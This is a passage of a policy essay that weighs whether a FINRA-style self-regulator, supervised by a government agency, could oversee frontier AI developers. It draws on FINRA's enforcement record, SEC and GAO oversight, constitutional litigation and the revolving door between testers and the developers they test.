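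A lax regulator would record less misconduct, so a high recorded rate isn't itself evidence of leniency. The rehiring is more troubling because FINRA decides who may work as a broker. But many of the records are settlements in which nobody proved anything, and FINRA could hardly ban everyone who had settled. Formal sanctions are a better test. The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System* cites research by Alpha Architect, an asset manager, in which about 30% of brokers whom FINRA had sanctioned were still active within two years. The firms that hired them had a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than firms that didn't.

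Investors can avoid these brokers only if the records are complete. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,000 requests that brokers made between 2007 and 2016 to erase customers' complaints from their records. Arbitrators in FINRA's forum granted most of the requests. Customers who had already settled had little reason to show up, so the arbitrators often heard only from the broker.

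Brokers who got a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of work they did, because a broker who sells risky products will attract more complaints, both true and false. But the erased complaints would still have helped investors reading the record see which brokers were likely to cause trouble.

FINRA tightened the process in October 2023, with the SEC's approval. A broker who files a separate request now needs the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators chosen at random. State regulators receive notice and can take part, and brokers have deadlines for filing requests.

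FINRA panels still erase customer complaints after settlements. One customer claimed to have lost $470,000 through Edward Rudiger of Reid & Rudiger. The firm settled for $65,000 in August 2025, and in October a FINRA panel agreed to remove the complaint from his record. Eight months later FINRA barred him from the industry. The complaint may have been unfounded, but a customer who looked him up that winter would not have seen it.

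### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's worst known failures involved two of the largest frauds in American history, run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who both controlled FINRA member firms. After the schemes collapsed, a committee of FINRA's own governors investigated what the examiners had missed and reported in 2009. Charles Bowsher, a former head of the government's audit office, led the committee.

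Stanford's brokers sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua, in a fraud of about $7 billion. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA credible warnings about the certificates. The staff did not follow up properly, partly because they doubted the certificates were securities and therefore within FINRA's powers. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect. The committee still thought FINRA's examiners had come across facts at his brokerage that they should have pursued. It recommended better fraud detection and asked for authority over investment advisers, which Congress never granted.

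Madoff had been an officer of the NASD and chairman of Nasdaq, but his influence may not explain why FINRA missed his fraud, because the SEC missed it too. The SEC, unlike FINRA, had authority over his advisory business, and it gets its budget from Congress. Its inspector general counted six substantive complaints about Madoff's operation between 1992 and 2008. The SEC's examiners in Fort Worth had also suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, but the agency made no serious effort to investigate until 2005.

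Both regulators failed, so industry funding isn't needed to explain what happened, though it could still have contributed at FINRA. The committee's members were FINRA governors judging their own organization, and it was more comfortable for them to find a gap in FINRA's legal powers than it would have been to find that FINRA had deferred to a prominent member.

### Large firms and small firms

Kahn doesn't name the whistleblowers or describe their cases. But their charge implies that FINRA treats large firms more gently than small ones, a pattern that could show up in the figures.

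The law firm CSG Law counted FINRA's formal disciplinary actions for 2025, and InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reported the results:

| Formal disciplinary actions | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Change, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Against small firms | up 27%, to 103 | up more than 90% |
| Against large firms | down more than 30% | down about 32% |
| All actions, including those against individuals | down about 23% | not given |

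FINRA rejected the 90% figure and said its own analysis showed "a far more modest increase", without giving a number. The total for 2025 is also uncertain. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* puts the fall in new disciplinary actions at 14.4%, not 23%. *FINRA Progress Report*, from the compliance software vendor AscentAI, adds that expulsions fell from four to one, suspensions by about a third, and money returned to customers by 28.8%.

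These figures are consistent with the whistleblowers' charge, but they don't reflect the size or seriousness of each case. One action against a large bank can cover thousands of customers, while an action against a small firm may concern a late filing. Lisa Colone of CSG Law, a former chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, said there could be legitimate reasons for the rise in cases against small firms. Large firms may also have behaved better in 2025.

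The overall fall may also be due to FINRA's staff cuts that year or the federal administration's push for lighter regulation everywhere. If FINRA's members had persuaded it to go easy on them, the numbers would be much the same.

### The 2026 review of enforcement

In July 2025 FINRA also hired Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to suggest improvements to its enforcement program. Their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026), came out on 30 June 2026. They say they took no position on whether FINRA should bring more or fewer cases. They didn't analyse its past cases, and they describe their proposals as personal judgment informed by dozens of meetings with FINRA's staff, member firms, investor advocates and others. The report therefore can't show whether FINRA has been lenient.

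FINRA is being pushed to give firms under investigation more protection. Under the proposed changes, firms would learn early what they were suspected of and could respond before the case took shape. They could challenge a demand for information before a neutral official. Enforcement staff would generally stay out of meetings with firms until another department had formally referred the case to them. *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, from the law firm Katten, observes that the changes would answer many of the members' longstanding complaints. Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* expects some of the changes to shift the balance significantly toward accused firms.

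Some of these changes are fair. Spartan Capital could not respond to a calculation it had never seen, and a regulator that has to explain itself will make fewer such mistakes. Others could weaken protection for investors. Eckert and Paredes want time limits on cases, with exceptions such as continuing violations. FINRA filed its complaint against Reid & Rudiger in March 2026, about six years after the investigation began. Under a five-year limit, FINRA could not have brought a case over trades from before March 2021 unless an exception applied.

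Two of the recommendations concern who decides disciplinary cases. An office of FINRA staff, separate from the enforcement department, now approves every settlement. Eckert and Paredes ask FINRA to consider returning that job to the National Adjudicatory Council, a body of up to 15 people, nearly half of them from the industry. They also want the chief executive to be more involved in particular cases before they are resolved. The chief executive answers to the board, and FINRA is asking the SEC to allow industry governors to hold a majority of its seats. Each change has a respectable purpose, but together they would bring members closer to decisions about individual penalties than they have been since the 1996 reforms.

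Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, welcomed the report. He replied that FINRA should judge its enforcement by whether cases reach the right outcome, not by their number or the size of fines, and that restitution for investors should have priority. He wants FINRA to deal with risks before discipline becomes necessary but stay ready to pursue wrongdoers "vigorously". In its April progress report, FINRA (2026) similarly presents close work with its members, investors and others as a way to fight fraud and keep its rules up to date.

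That is a reasonable theory of regulation, since a firm that fixes a problem after a phone call protects its customers sooner than one that litigates for three years. But a regulator under its members' influence would say the same thing. Neither side is satisfied so far. *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (Waddell, 2026) reports that at the hearing in March, a representative of investors' lawyers called FINRA's recent notices unwieldy and ambiguous, while the head of a bond dealers' association wanted real rule changes instead of more consultation documents.

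### Whether the members' influence is the cause

There is fair evidence that FINRA has been slow to act against some bad firms and too forgiving about brokers' records. But the conflict-of-interest objection also requires that the members' influence caused these faults. The natural comparison is a government agency that has no members but shows the same faults.

Stavros Gadinis made part of that comparison in *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2012). He examined the SEC's enforcement actions against brokerages in several years before the 2008 crisis and compared large firms with small ones. The SEC was more likely to charge a large firm without naming any individual. For similar violations and harm to investors, it was more likely to bring a large firm before its own administrative judges rather than take it to court. In those administrative cases, it was less likely to bar the large firms'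 employees from the industry.

Brokerages don't fund the SEC directly or sit on its commission, so a regulator can evidently treat large firms more gently without either arrangement. Large firms can afford better lawyers. It is also harder to trace responsibility to one person in a company with thousands of employees, and a regulator with limited staff may prefer a quick settlement to a long case. These factors would affect FINRA too.

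However, Gadinis's study doesn't clear FINRA. SEC lawyers often go on to work for large financial firms or the law firms that defend them, so the SEC has a conflict of interest of its own. The study also shows only that both regulators may favour large firms, not that they do so equally. If FINRA's bias were twice as strong as the SEC's, its members' money and votes could still explain the difference.

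Some of FINRA's decisions are hard to reconcile with its members having strong influence over it. According to Financial Planning's *In FINRA’s new crosshairs?*, FINRA at first didn't propose to tell the public which firms it had restricted, but changed its mind after critics objected. Cetera, a large network of brokerages, then warned that the stigma of being publicly labelled as restricted could make a firm fail. FINRA told the SEC it wanted to go ahead anyway, and the labels took effect. The enforcement complaints that the 2026 review took up had also been "longstanding", which suggests that FINRA had resisted its members for years.

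In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022), Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson found that some brokers with bad records leave FINRA's jurisdiction and keep advising customers under state insurance regulators, whose oversight is lighter. For these brokers, at least, the industry's self-regulator seems to be stricter than the government regulators.

Unlike the critics, Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority: Not Self-Regulation after All* (2015) that the industry no longer really controls FINRA, because member firms have lost their majority on the board and the SEC supervises FINRA closely. FINRA is also exempt from many of the checks on a government agency, such as having to ask Congress for its budget. In her view, it isn't properly accountable to either the industry or the public.

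If Peirce is right, members have too little control over FINRA to explain much leniency, and the small firms' complaints of harsh treatment are unsurprising. But her argument is mostly about formal control. It doesn't rule out informal influence, such as staff softening a settlement because they expect to meet the same executives on a committee next month. She also treats the industry as a single group, though a few large firms have far more money and lawyers than the rest.

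The Nasdaq case therefore remains the best evidence of influence, because nobody has published anything comparable from inside FINRA. The right statistical comparison could help. The SEC could borrow from Agarwal and colleagues' study of bank supervisors and re-examine a random sample of the large and small brokerages that FINRA had just examined. If SEC examiners with no more time or legal power than FINRA's found more serious problems at the large firms that FINRA had passed, but not at the small ones, influence would be the most likely explanation.

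## Whether government supervision cures the conflict

The SEC could run that comparison because it supervises FINRA as well as the brokerages. Its supervision is also the main reply to the conflict-of-interest objection. If FINRA's members talk it into a weak rule or a soft penalty, a government agency where they have no seats can step in.

### What the SEC can do

SEC staff decide whether a rule that FINRA proposes is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC has been able to reject a proposal directly. It can also add, change or delete rules on its own initiative, a power that Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have as well. These powers work best against bad rules that FINRA proposes. If FINRA never proposes a rule that investors need, the SEC has to notice that it is missing and write the rule itself.

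The SEC also inspects FINRA. Some inspections cover a whole program, such as arbitration, and others examine how FINRA handled one subject at several firms. The SEC also checks FINRA's work at individual brokerages, usually because its own examiners found problems there that FINRA perhaps should have caught. These checks resemble the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that the SEC picks cases where something already looks wrong. The checks can therefore expose a bad examination without showing how often FINRA's examinations are bad.

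Brokerages and brokers can appeal to the SEC when FINRA punishes them. This protects them from harsh decisions but does little for investors, since nobody appeals when FINRA drops an investigation or settles for a light penalty.

Finally, the SEC can bring its own case against a brokerage, even if the firm has persuaded FINRA to go easy on it. This may be the most useful power against leniency, although Gadinis's findings suggest that the SEC has been gentler with large firms too.

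### What the government's auditors found

The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. The first review, GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2012), found that the SEC regularly reviewed FINRA's everyday work. Between 2005 and 2010, the SEC inspected FINRA's district offices 29 times and generally found their examinations of brokerages thorough, though some had sampled too few records or documented too little.

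The SEC had paid much less attention to the areas where conflicts of interest would arise. It had not historically examined conflicts on FINRA's board, or whether governors stepped aside from decisions that affected them. It had not reviewed executive pay during those six years, or examined whether FINRA had enough money. SEC officials blamed competing priorities and limited resources. In April 2012 the group that inspected FINRA and the other SROs had 33 employees. They had concentrated on the departments they thought mattered most to investors. That is understandable, but a board can favour its members through rules and budgets even when every examiner does their job properly.

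The SEC then widened its inspections. By 2018 they had covered all ten areas that the Dodd-Frank Act lists, including governance and funding, according to Mondaq's *GAO Reviews SEC Oversight of FINRA*.

GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) was more critical of the SEC's oversight. The SEC had completed 69 reviews of FINRA in three years, and FINRA typically proposed fixes for the problems the SEC found. But the SEC had no written procedure for deciding which fixes to track, or how often. It judged its own performance by ten measures that counted completed tasks, such as meetings with FINRA, regardless of their results. GAO had already asked for better measures in 2015, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC urged to beef up FINRA oversight* (2015).

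FINRA generally didn't have to fix the faults that SEC inspectors found. Federal law has few specific rules about how FINRA must oversee brokerages, so most of these faults aren't violations. The SEC can take enforcement action only if FINRA breaks a rule or fails to carry out its legal responsibilities. At the time of the 2021 review, the SEC had last taken such action in 2011.

Emily Gordy, a former FINRA enforcement official, told InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra* that the SEC's oversight program seemed "a little loose" but that GAO had not exposed any weakness in FINRA's examinations. She's right about the second point, but GAO wasn't looking for weaknesses in those examinations. It studied how the SEC supervises FINRA and did not check the SEC's findings. The published review also leaves out how many problems the SEC found and what they were, because the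 SEC considers that information confidential. Outsiders therefore can't use the review to tell whether supervision has made FINRA stricter.

The 1996 case against the NASD shows that the SEC can force large changes on an SRO when it decides to. But by then, two finance professors had published evidence that something was wrong.

### Choosing a supervisor for AI

SEC staff can read a brokerage's trading records and judge for themselves whether FINRA missed something, but they couldn't do the same with a frontier model. Suppose an AI self-regulator reports that a model passed because it refused 97% of dangerous requests about biology. The SEC could confirm that testers sent the right number of requests and that the right person signed the report, but it couldn't tell whether the requests were too easy, which is probably how a test would be made lenient.

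Thomas considers several other supervisors and finds something wrong with all of them:

| Candidate | Thomas's objection |
|---|---|
| SEC | Lacks technical expertise and security clearances |
| Federal Trade Commission, Federal Communications Commission | Political baggage and unsuitable cultures |
| New independent agency | Hardest to get through Congress, and could take years to build |
| Committee of several agencies | Cumbersome |
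| Department of Energy | Not used to regulating, and would treat everything as an energy question |
| Treasury | Too far from the technology |
| Department of Commerce | Leans toward industry |

These are quick judgments, and the one about the Department of Energy seems too hasty. The department oversees most of the national laboratories, which Hassabis wants to involve in testing because of their experience with dangerous technologies.

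Thomas chooses Commerce because CAISI is there. He would build a new supervisor around CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies, separate from the standards institute that now houses CAISI. Such a supervisor could repeat the self-regulator's tests if it had enough staff and access to the models. But it would sit in a department that traditionally promotes American industry, so it would have a secondary interest of its own in the developers' success. Thomas replies that any supervisor will now follow the party in power, wherever Congress puts it, which may be true but doesn't make Commerce neutral.

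His supervisor would have some powers that the SEC lacks or seldom uses. It could order the self-regulator to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The self-regulator would have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting that duty. This would partly close the gap GAO found in 2021, when FINRA could usually ignore an inspector's criticism without breaking any law.

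The supervisor would also decide which companies had to join, because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports an AI self-regulator but also argues that members shouldn't control this threshold. It calls for federal review to be "load-bearing rather than nominal".

### The supervisor's own politics

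In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause. The Supreme Court upheld the firing 6–3 on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". The decision overruled a 1935 precedent and lets presidents remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court protected the Federal Reserve in a separate case the same day, but Thomas doesn't consider the Fed as a supervisor for AI.

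If the president can fire the head of a supervisory agency at any time, the agency has a strong reason to please the president. A president who has promised that America will win the AI race may want every American model to pass, while one who is quarrelling with a developer may want that developer's model to fail. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a new model, Fable 5, and lifted the controls after informal negotiations. The SEC's commissioners, who are deciding whether FINRA may give up its public majority, can also lose their jobs at any time.

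Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the self-regulator's board, whose members the president can't remove. But he also relies on the supervisor to stop the industry from capturing that board, and these two parts of his answer are in tension.

If the board blocked a model that the president wanted released, the developer could appeal to the supervisor, which could overturn the decision and let the model go on sale. The supervisor would also approve the rules and the budget, and could veto new independent governors, so a president who wanted lenient tests could get them without removing anyone from the board. Congress could prevent this by limiting the supervisor's powers, but the same limits would restrict a supervisor trying to make a developer-controlled board stricter.

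Thomas proposes some limits of this kind. The supervisor could edit rules only within a defined range of subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be challenged in court. These limits would help by making political interference slower and more visible, since the supervisor would have to overrule the board on the record, whereas the head of an ordinary agency could quietly drop a case. But a board under the developers' influence would probably challenge edits in court when they tightened the rules and accept those that weakened them.

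The board and the supervisor therefore protect the public best when they want different things. If both favored the developers, for instance because the president wanted faster releases and the industry had found agreeable governors, neither would correct the other.

### Private regulators and the Constitution

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how independent Congress can make the self-regulator, because Congress can't give government power to a private organization and leave it unsupervised. Private bodies may play "an advisory role" if federal officials keep "decision-making authority", according to the Congressional Research Service's (2026) account of the law since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

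Alpine Securities, a brokerage, used the doctrine against FINRA after FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine argued that if FINRA was private, it had too much power with too little oversight, and if it was part of the government, the hearing officers who judge its cases should have been appointed as government officers.

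In November 2024 the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled narrowly for Alpine, finding that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. It stopped FINRA from doing so while the case continued. All three judges agreed on this, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), but they split two to one on FINRA's wider authority. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the whole fast-track proceeding because he thought FINRA exercised significant government power throughout it.

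The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The same day, FINRA moved to propose a rule requiring SEC review before any expulsion takes effect, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that a trial judge dismissed most of the remaining constitutional claims by Alpine and another brokerage in April 2026. FINRA has therefore kept nearly all its powers so far.

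The most serious threat to the model comes from litigation over horse racing's regulator. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the law behind the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. Congress responded by letting the Federal Trade Commission rewrite the Authority's rules, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*. The Fifth Circuit (2026) accepted that fix for the rules but still objected to how the law was enforced, holding in a decision reissued in June that the Authority rather than the commission was in charge of enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law because it thought the commission had "the final say", according to the State Bar of Michigan. FBT Gibbons expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026).

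If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, a government agency would need real control over an AI self-regulator's investigations and prosecutions, beyond hearing appeals. Google and Hassabis both leave supervision vague, so their plans would need much tighter government control before the rules could bind anyone. The planned Standards Authority avoids this legal problem by being voluntary, but it has no supervisor to cure the conflict of interest.

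### Morgan's argument

Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, argues that no amount of government supervision would be enough. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. In Morgan's view, the people at FINRA who examine brokerages, enforce federal law and write binding rules exercise executive power, but none of them has a valid appointment. The same objection would apply to an AI regulator modeled on FINRA.

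The Washington Legal Foundation has made this argument to the DC Circuit in *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026), a challenge to penalties that FINRA imposed and the SEC upheld. No court has yet struck FINRA down on this ground. But Judge Walker wrote in 2023 that FINRA's hearing officers closely resemble the SEC's in-house judges, whom the Supreme Court had classed as officers of the United States.

FINRA's defenders point out that it is a private organization whose members agree to its rules. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), an article in the Wayne Law Review's online edition, faults critics for ignoring this contractual basis. The defense was stronger when brokers had a choice, but since 1983 the law has generally required them to join. In *Smith v. SEC*, a 2026 case about a brokerage owner whom FINRA had barred, Judge Eric Murphy of the Sixth Circuit questioned whether the government can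 make people give up constitutional rights as a condition of working in an industry. Judge Readler wrote in the majority opinion that the owner "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial if he had asked in time, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). An AI self-regulator would have even less of a contractual basis if Congress required developers to join from the start.

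Tighter supervision helps with the nondelegation problem but may strengthen Morgan's argument, because a private body that takes directions from an agency looks more like part of that agency. If he won, government officials would have to appoint the people who run the self-regulator. Developers would lose their elected seats, which would answer much of the conflict-of-interest objection. But Thomas would also lose his protected board, and the regulator would look rather like the FDA.

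### Frazier's dilemma

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts much of the case for private expertise. In the abstract of his paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he writes that government lacks the knowledge and speed to test frontier models well. But he thinks supporters of a FINRA for AI overlook the constitutional barriers and the record of earlier self-regulators.

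In an August commentary for the Cato Institute, Frazier describes how the SEC's role grew. Its chairman in the late 1930s, William O. Douglas, wanted the exchanges to take the lead in regulating themselves while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to approve and alter the exchanges' rules and review their disciplinary decisions. Frazier expects the same in AI. He expects that a loosely supervised private body will exercise public power without enough accountability, and that close supervision will bring back, through approvals and appeals, the delays that people wanted to avoid.

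Government approval could be too slow for Hassabis's plan to revise tests perhaps every quarter. The SEC normally has 45 to 90 days to make a first decision. If each new test were a binding rule and the supervisor took that long to approve it, a test ready on 1 January would take effect between mid-February and the start of April, when its replacement would be due. Hassabis also eventually wants the tests kept secret, which public comment would make impossible.

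The supervisor could instead approve a general rule once and let the self-regulator's staff choose the questions. That would be much faster, but the government would no longer check the choice of questions, where the developers' influence would then matter most.

Blocked models raise a similar problem. If courts treated them like expelled brokerages, the supervisor might have to review each decision to block a model before it took effect. Congress could keep a dangerous model off the market in the meantime by forbidding release until the review ended, and it could set a short deadline for the review. Frazier also recommends fixed deadlines, and would have Congress decide in advance whether a developer can release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. To meet such deadlines, the supervisor would need its own testers, so the government would have to hire some of the same expensive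 people that the private body was meant to attract.

Frazier would split the job among several smaller private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already has expertise in the relevant risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cybersecurity, and the Department of Health and Human Services might supervise one for biology. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. The private bodies would do the research and testing, but penalties and bans would require a government decision or prompt government review.

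Frazier's plan gives each body a better-informed supervisor than the SEC would be. But he also wants evaluators to compete, and if developers could choose among them, the evaluators would have the same reason to be generous that S&P had after 1974. He recognizes the danger of a race toward weaker standards and hopes that the federal minimum, cross-audits and published performance figures will prevent it.

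Punished firms bring the court cases, so the rulings protect them from private power by requiring the government to check decisions to expel, fine or block. No developer will sue over passing too easily, so the cases don't address lenient decisions. A law written only to satisfy the courts could therefore have the supervisor review every failed model and none of the passes, which would slow down strict decisions and let lenient ones through. To address the conflict of interest, Congress would also have to require the supervisor to retest a random sample of the models that the self-regulator had passed.

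## What changes when the members are AI developers

FINRA's record counts against an AI self-regulator only to the extent that the two would face the same pressures. FINRA has about 3,200 members, most of them small, and customers who lose money complain. An AI self-regulator would have far fewer members and would exist mainly to prevent disasters that haven't happened yet. It would also have trouble finding testers who had never worked for the companies they were testing.

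### A handful of members

Six companies signed the White House accord in September, few enough to do so at one meeting. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump also planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups find it easier to act together. King and Lenox summarize his reasoning in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the chemical industry. Members of a large group who can enjoy a benefit without contributing to it will do so unless someone punishes them, but one member of a small group may gain enough from the benefit to provide it alone.

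Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $10 million and wins a weaker rule that saves the industry $100 million. Five developers of equal size would save $20 million each, so any one of them would profit from running the campaign alone. The average saving among 3,200 brokerages would be about $31,000. The largest brokerages would gain much more, but most firms would leave the campaign to others. The same arithmetic applies to paying for a good safety standard, so a small membership makes cooperation easier whether the members want strict rules or lenient ones.

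Thomas accepts that a membership of perhaps a dozen very influential companies concentrates power, but he thinks it also makes them easier to watch. He argues that the SEC's commissioners struggle to keep up with rule changes from many organizations, which is a fair point, and that Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokerages. But Madoff is a poor example because the SEC had received repeated complaints about him. Washington Mutual was the largest bank its supervisor oversaw, and the supervisor also knew it well but still deferred to it.

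Members would also have an interest in who else had to join. FINRA's members have little say in this because federal law defines a broker, but nobody has settled what counts as a frontier developer. Thomas points out that the threshold would decide both who bears the cost of the rules and who votes on them. A developer whose cheaper models fall just above the threshold would like to raise it. One that fears competition from a startup might like to lower it so that the startup has to pay for the same tests, although the startup would then get a vote too.

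Thomas would therefore leave the threshold to the supervisor, whereas Hassabis would have the Standards Body set the benchmarks that define a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June took the decision away from the industry. The government asks developers for early access to their most capable models and uses a classified benchmark to determine which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*. Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but a startup can't tell in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials set the threshold to suit a particular company. A published threshold with secret test questions would avoid most of these problems.

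### Whether rivals will police one another

Thomas writes, "Members want their rivals scrutinized." He reasons that each rule costs some developers more than others, so some developer always gains when the self-regulator enforces it. If one developer has already built good defenses against misuse by hackers and another would have to spend $50 million on them, the first has a strong reason to want strict enforcement.

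The argument is weaker for a rule that burdens everyone equally. Suppose the self-regulator proposes that developers test each model for 60 days before release instead of 30. If they all release a new model every six months, each model will still be on sale for six months, so no member gains on another. But every member's customers will be using models a month older than under the 30-day rule, and any foreign developer that escapes the rule will gain a month on all the members. Members therefore have no competitive reason to support the longer wait and some reason to oppose it. The same is true of making the tests harder for everyone or giving the self-regulator a larger budget.

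Thomas's first article offers a different reason why developers might agree to wait: their rivals would have to wait too. Thomas quotes Anthropic's explanation that it dropped a safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If developers really want more time to test, they should welcome a rule that binds them all equally.

This spring, a draft of Trump's executive order on AI would have let developers submit their best models for government vetting up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to Fortune (2026), but Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks led a last-minute push against it, and Trump backed off. Technology companies had wanted 14 days, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. The order Trump signed in June allows up to 30 days. Axios'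 *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change "the AI industry's latest victory".

The developers didn't act as a bloc, which supports Thomas's argument, and an independent majority on a board could look for allies among the companies that wanted more testing. But the review window still shrank by two-thirds. Supporting the longer window also committed a company to little, because the review was voluntary and the company could still hand its model over a week before launch. The episode doesn't show how Anthropic and OpenAI would have voted on a mandatory wait.

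Rivals can also learn not to challenge one another, as Nasdaq's dealers did when they avoided odd-eighth quotes. Five developers whose staff sit on the same committees would know that complaining about a competitor might bring a complaint in return. They would also have limited evidence, because a developer can test a rival's model once it is on sale but can't see what the rival told the self-regulator beforehand. Rivalry is therefore most useful after a model is released, for catching a developer that broke a rule, and least useful for making the rules strict enough.

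### Testers who come from the developers

Few people can test a frontier model properly, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that more and more of them work for private companies. The government's testing office, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per engineer, that would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. An AI self-regulator could afford more engineers, but it would have to hire many of them from its own members, and many would later go back.

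A tester who hopes for a job at a developer might go easy on its models. The best evidence comes from the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the period, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. Those who left might have been lenient to make friends at the firms, or tough to show their skill. deHaan and his colleagues looked at how much money the SEC won in each case, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside it, and whether the lawyers charged the chief executive personally.

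SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had, on average, been tougher while they worked there. Compared with lawyers whose later firms were in the middle of the range of specialization, those whose firms were at the 75th percentile had cases with 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a personal charge against the chief executive. This doesn't seem to be just because the best lawyers win more and get the best jobs, since all the good lawyers who left should then have looked tough, and only those who joined specialist firms did. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest.

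An AI tester would be in a different position from the SEC's lawyers, who went to work for law firms rather than for the companies they had prosecuted. A lawyer could anger a company and still impress the law firms that defended such companies. A tester's most likely employers are the developers themselves. They would value someone who had found a dangerous flaw in a model, but perhaps less if the discovery had cost them two months of sales.

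The other difference is that an AI tester's most important decision is whether a model passes, which corresponds to the SEC's decision whether to bring charges. deHaan and colleagues couldn't study that decision, because the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but didn't charge. They studied only cases in which it had already brought charges, and they left out senior officials and rule-writing.

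Some influence may be too diffuse for this kind of study to detect, a criticism made by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. ProMarket described another survey of SEC enforcement lawyers' careers, which found that none of those identified as working there in 2015 had left to represent investors in traditional lawsuits against companies. The survey's author suggests this may reflect "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry's side does without any exchange of favours. If all the SEC's lawyers shared that outlook, comparing those who left with those who stayed would not reveal it. Testers who trained at the same few companies might likewise agree that a risk is acceptable because every developer accepts it.

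A waiting period before testers could join a developer would help, but deHaan and colleagues warn that such restrictions can raise wages or drive away the best candidates. Paying 20 departing testers $1 million each to sit out a year would be expensive but possible, since the $20 million total is a tenth of the $200 million budget imagined earlier.

Testers on loan are a bigger problem than testers who have changed jobs, because the developer still decides their pay and promotion and expects them back. The SEC's lawyers had no such employer, so the study offers no reassurance about testers on loan. Thomas would have permanent staff do the testing, hoping they would become loyal to the self-regulator. He also suggests that the self-regulator could require a licence for the safety officers who sign off on each developer's evaluations. An officer who refused to approve a bad test could then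 take the licence to another company, as an actuary can, while one who approved it might lose the licence. That would give safety officers a career incentive to be strict, provided the self-regulator was willing to revoke licences.

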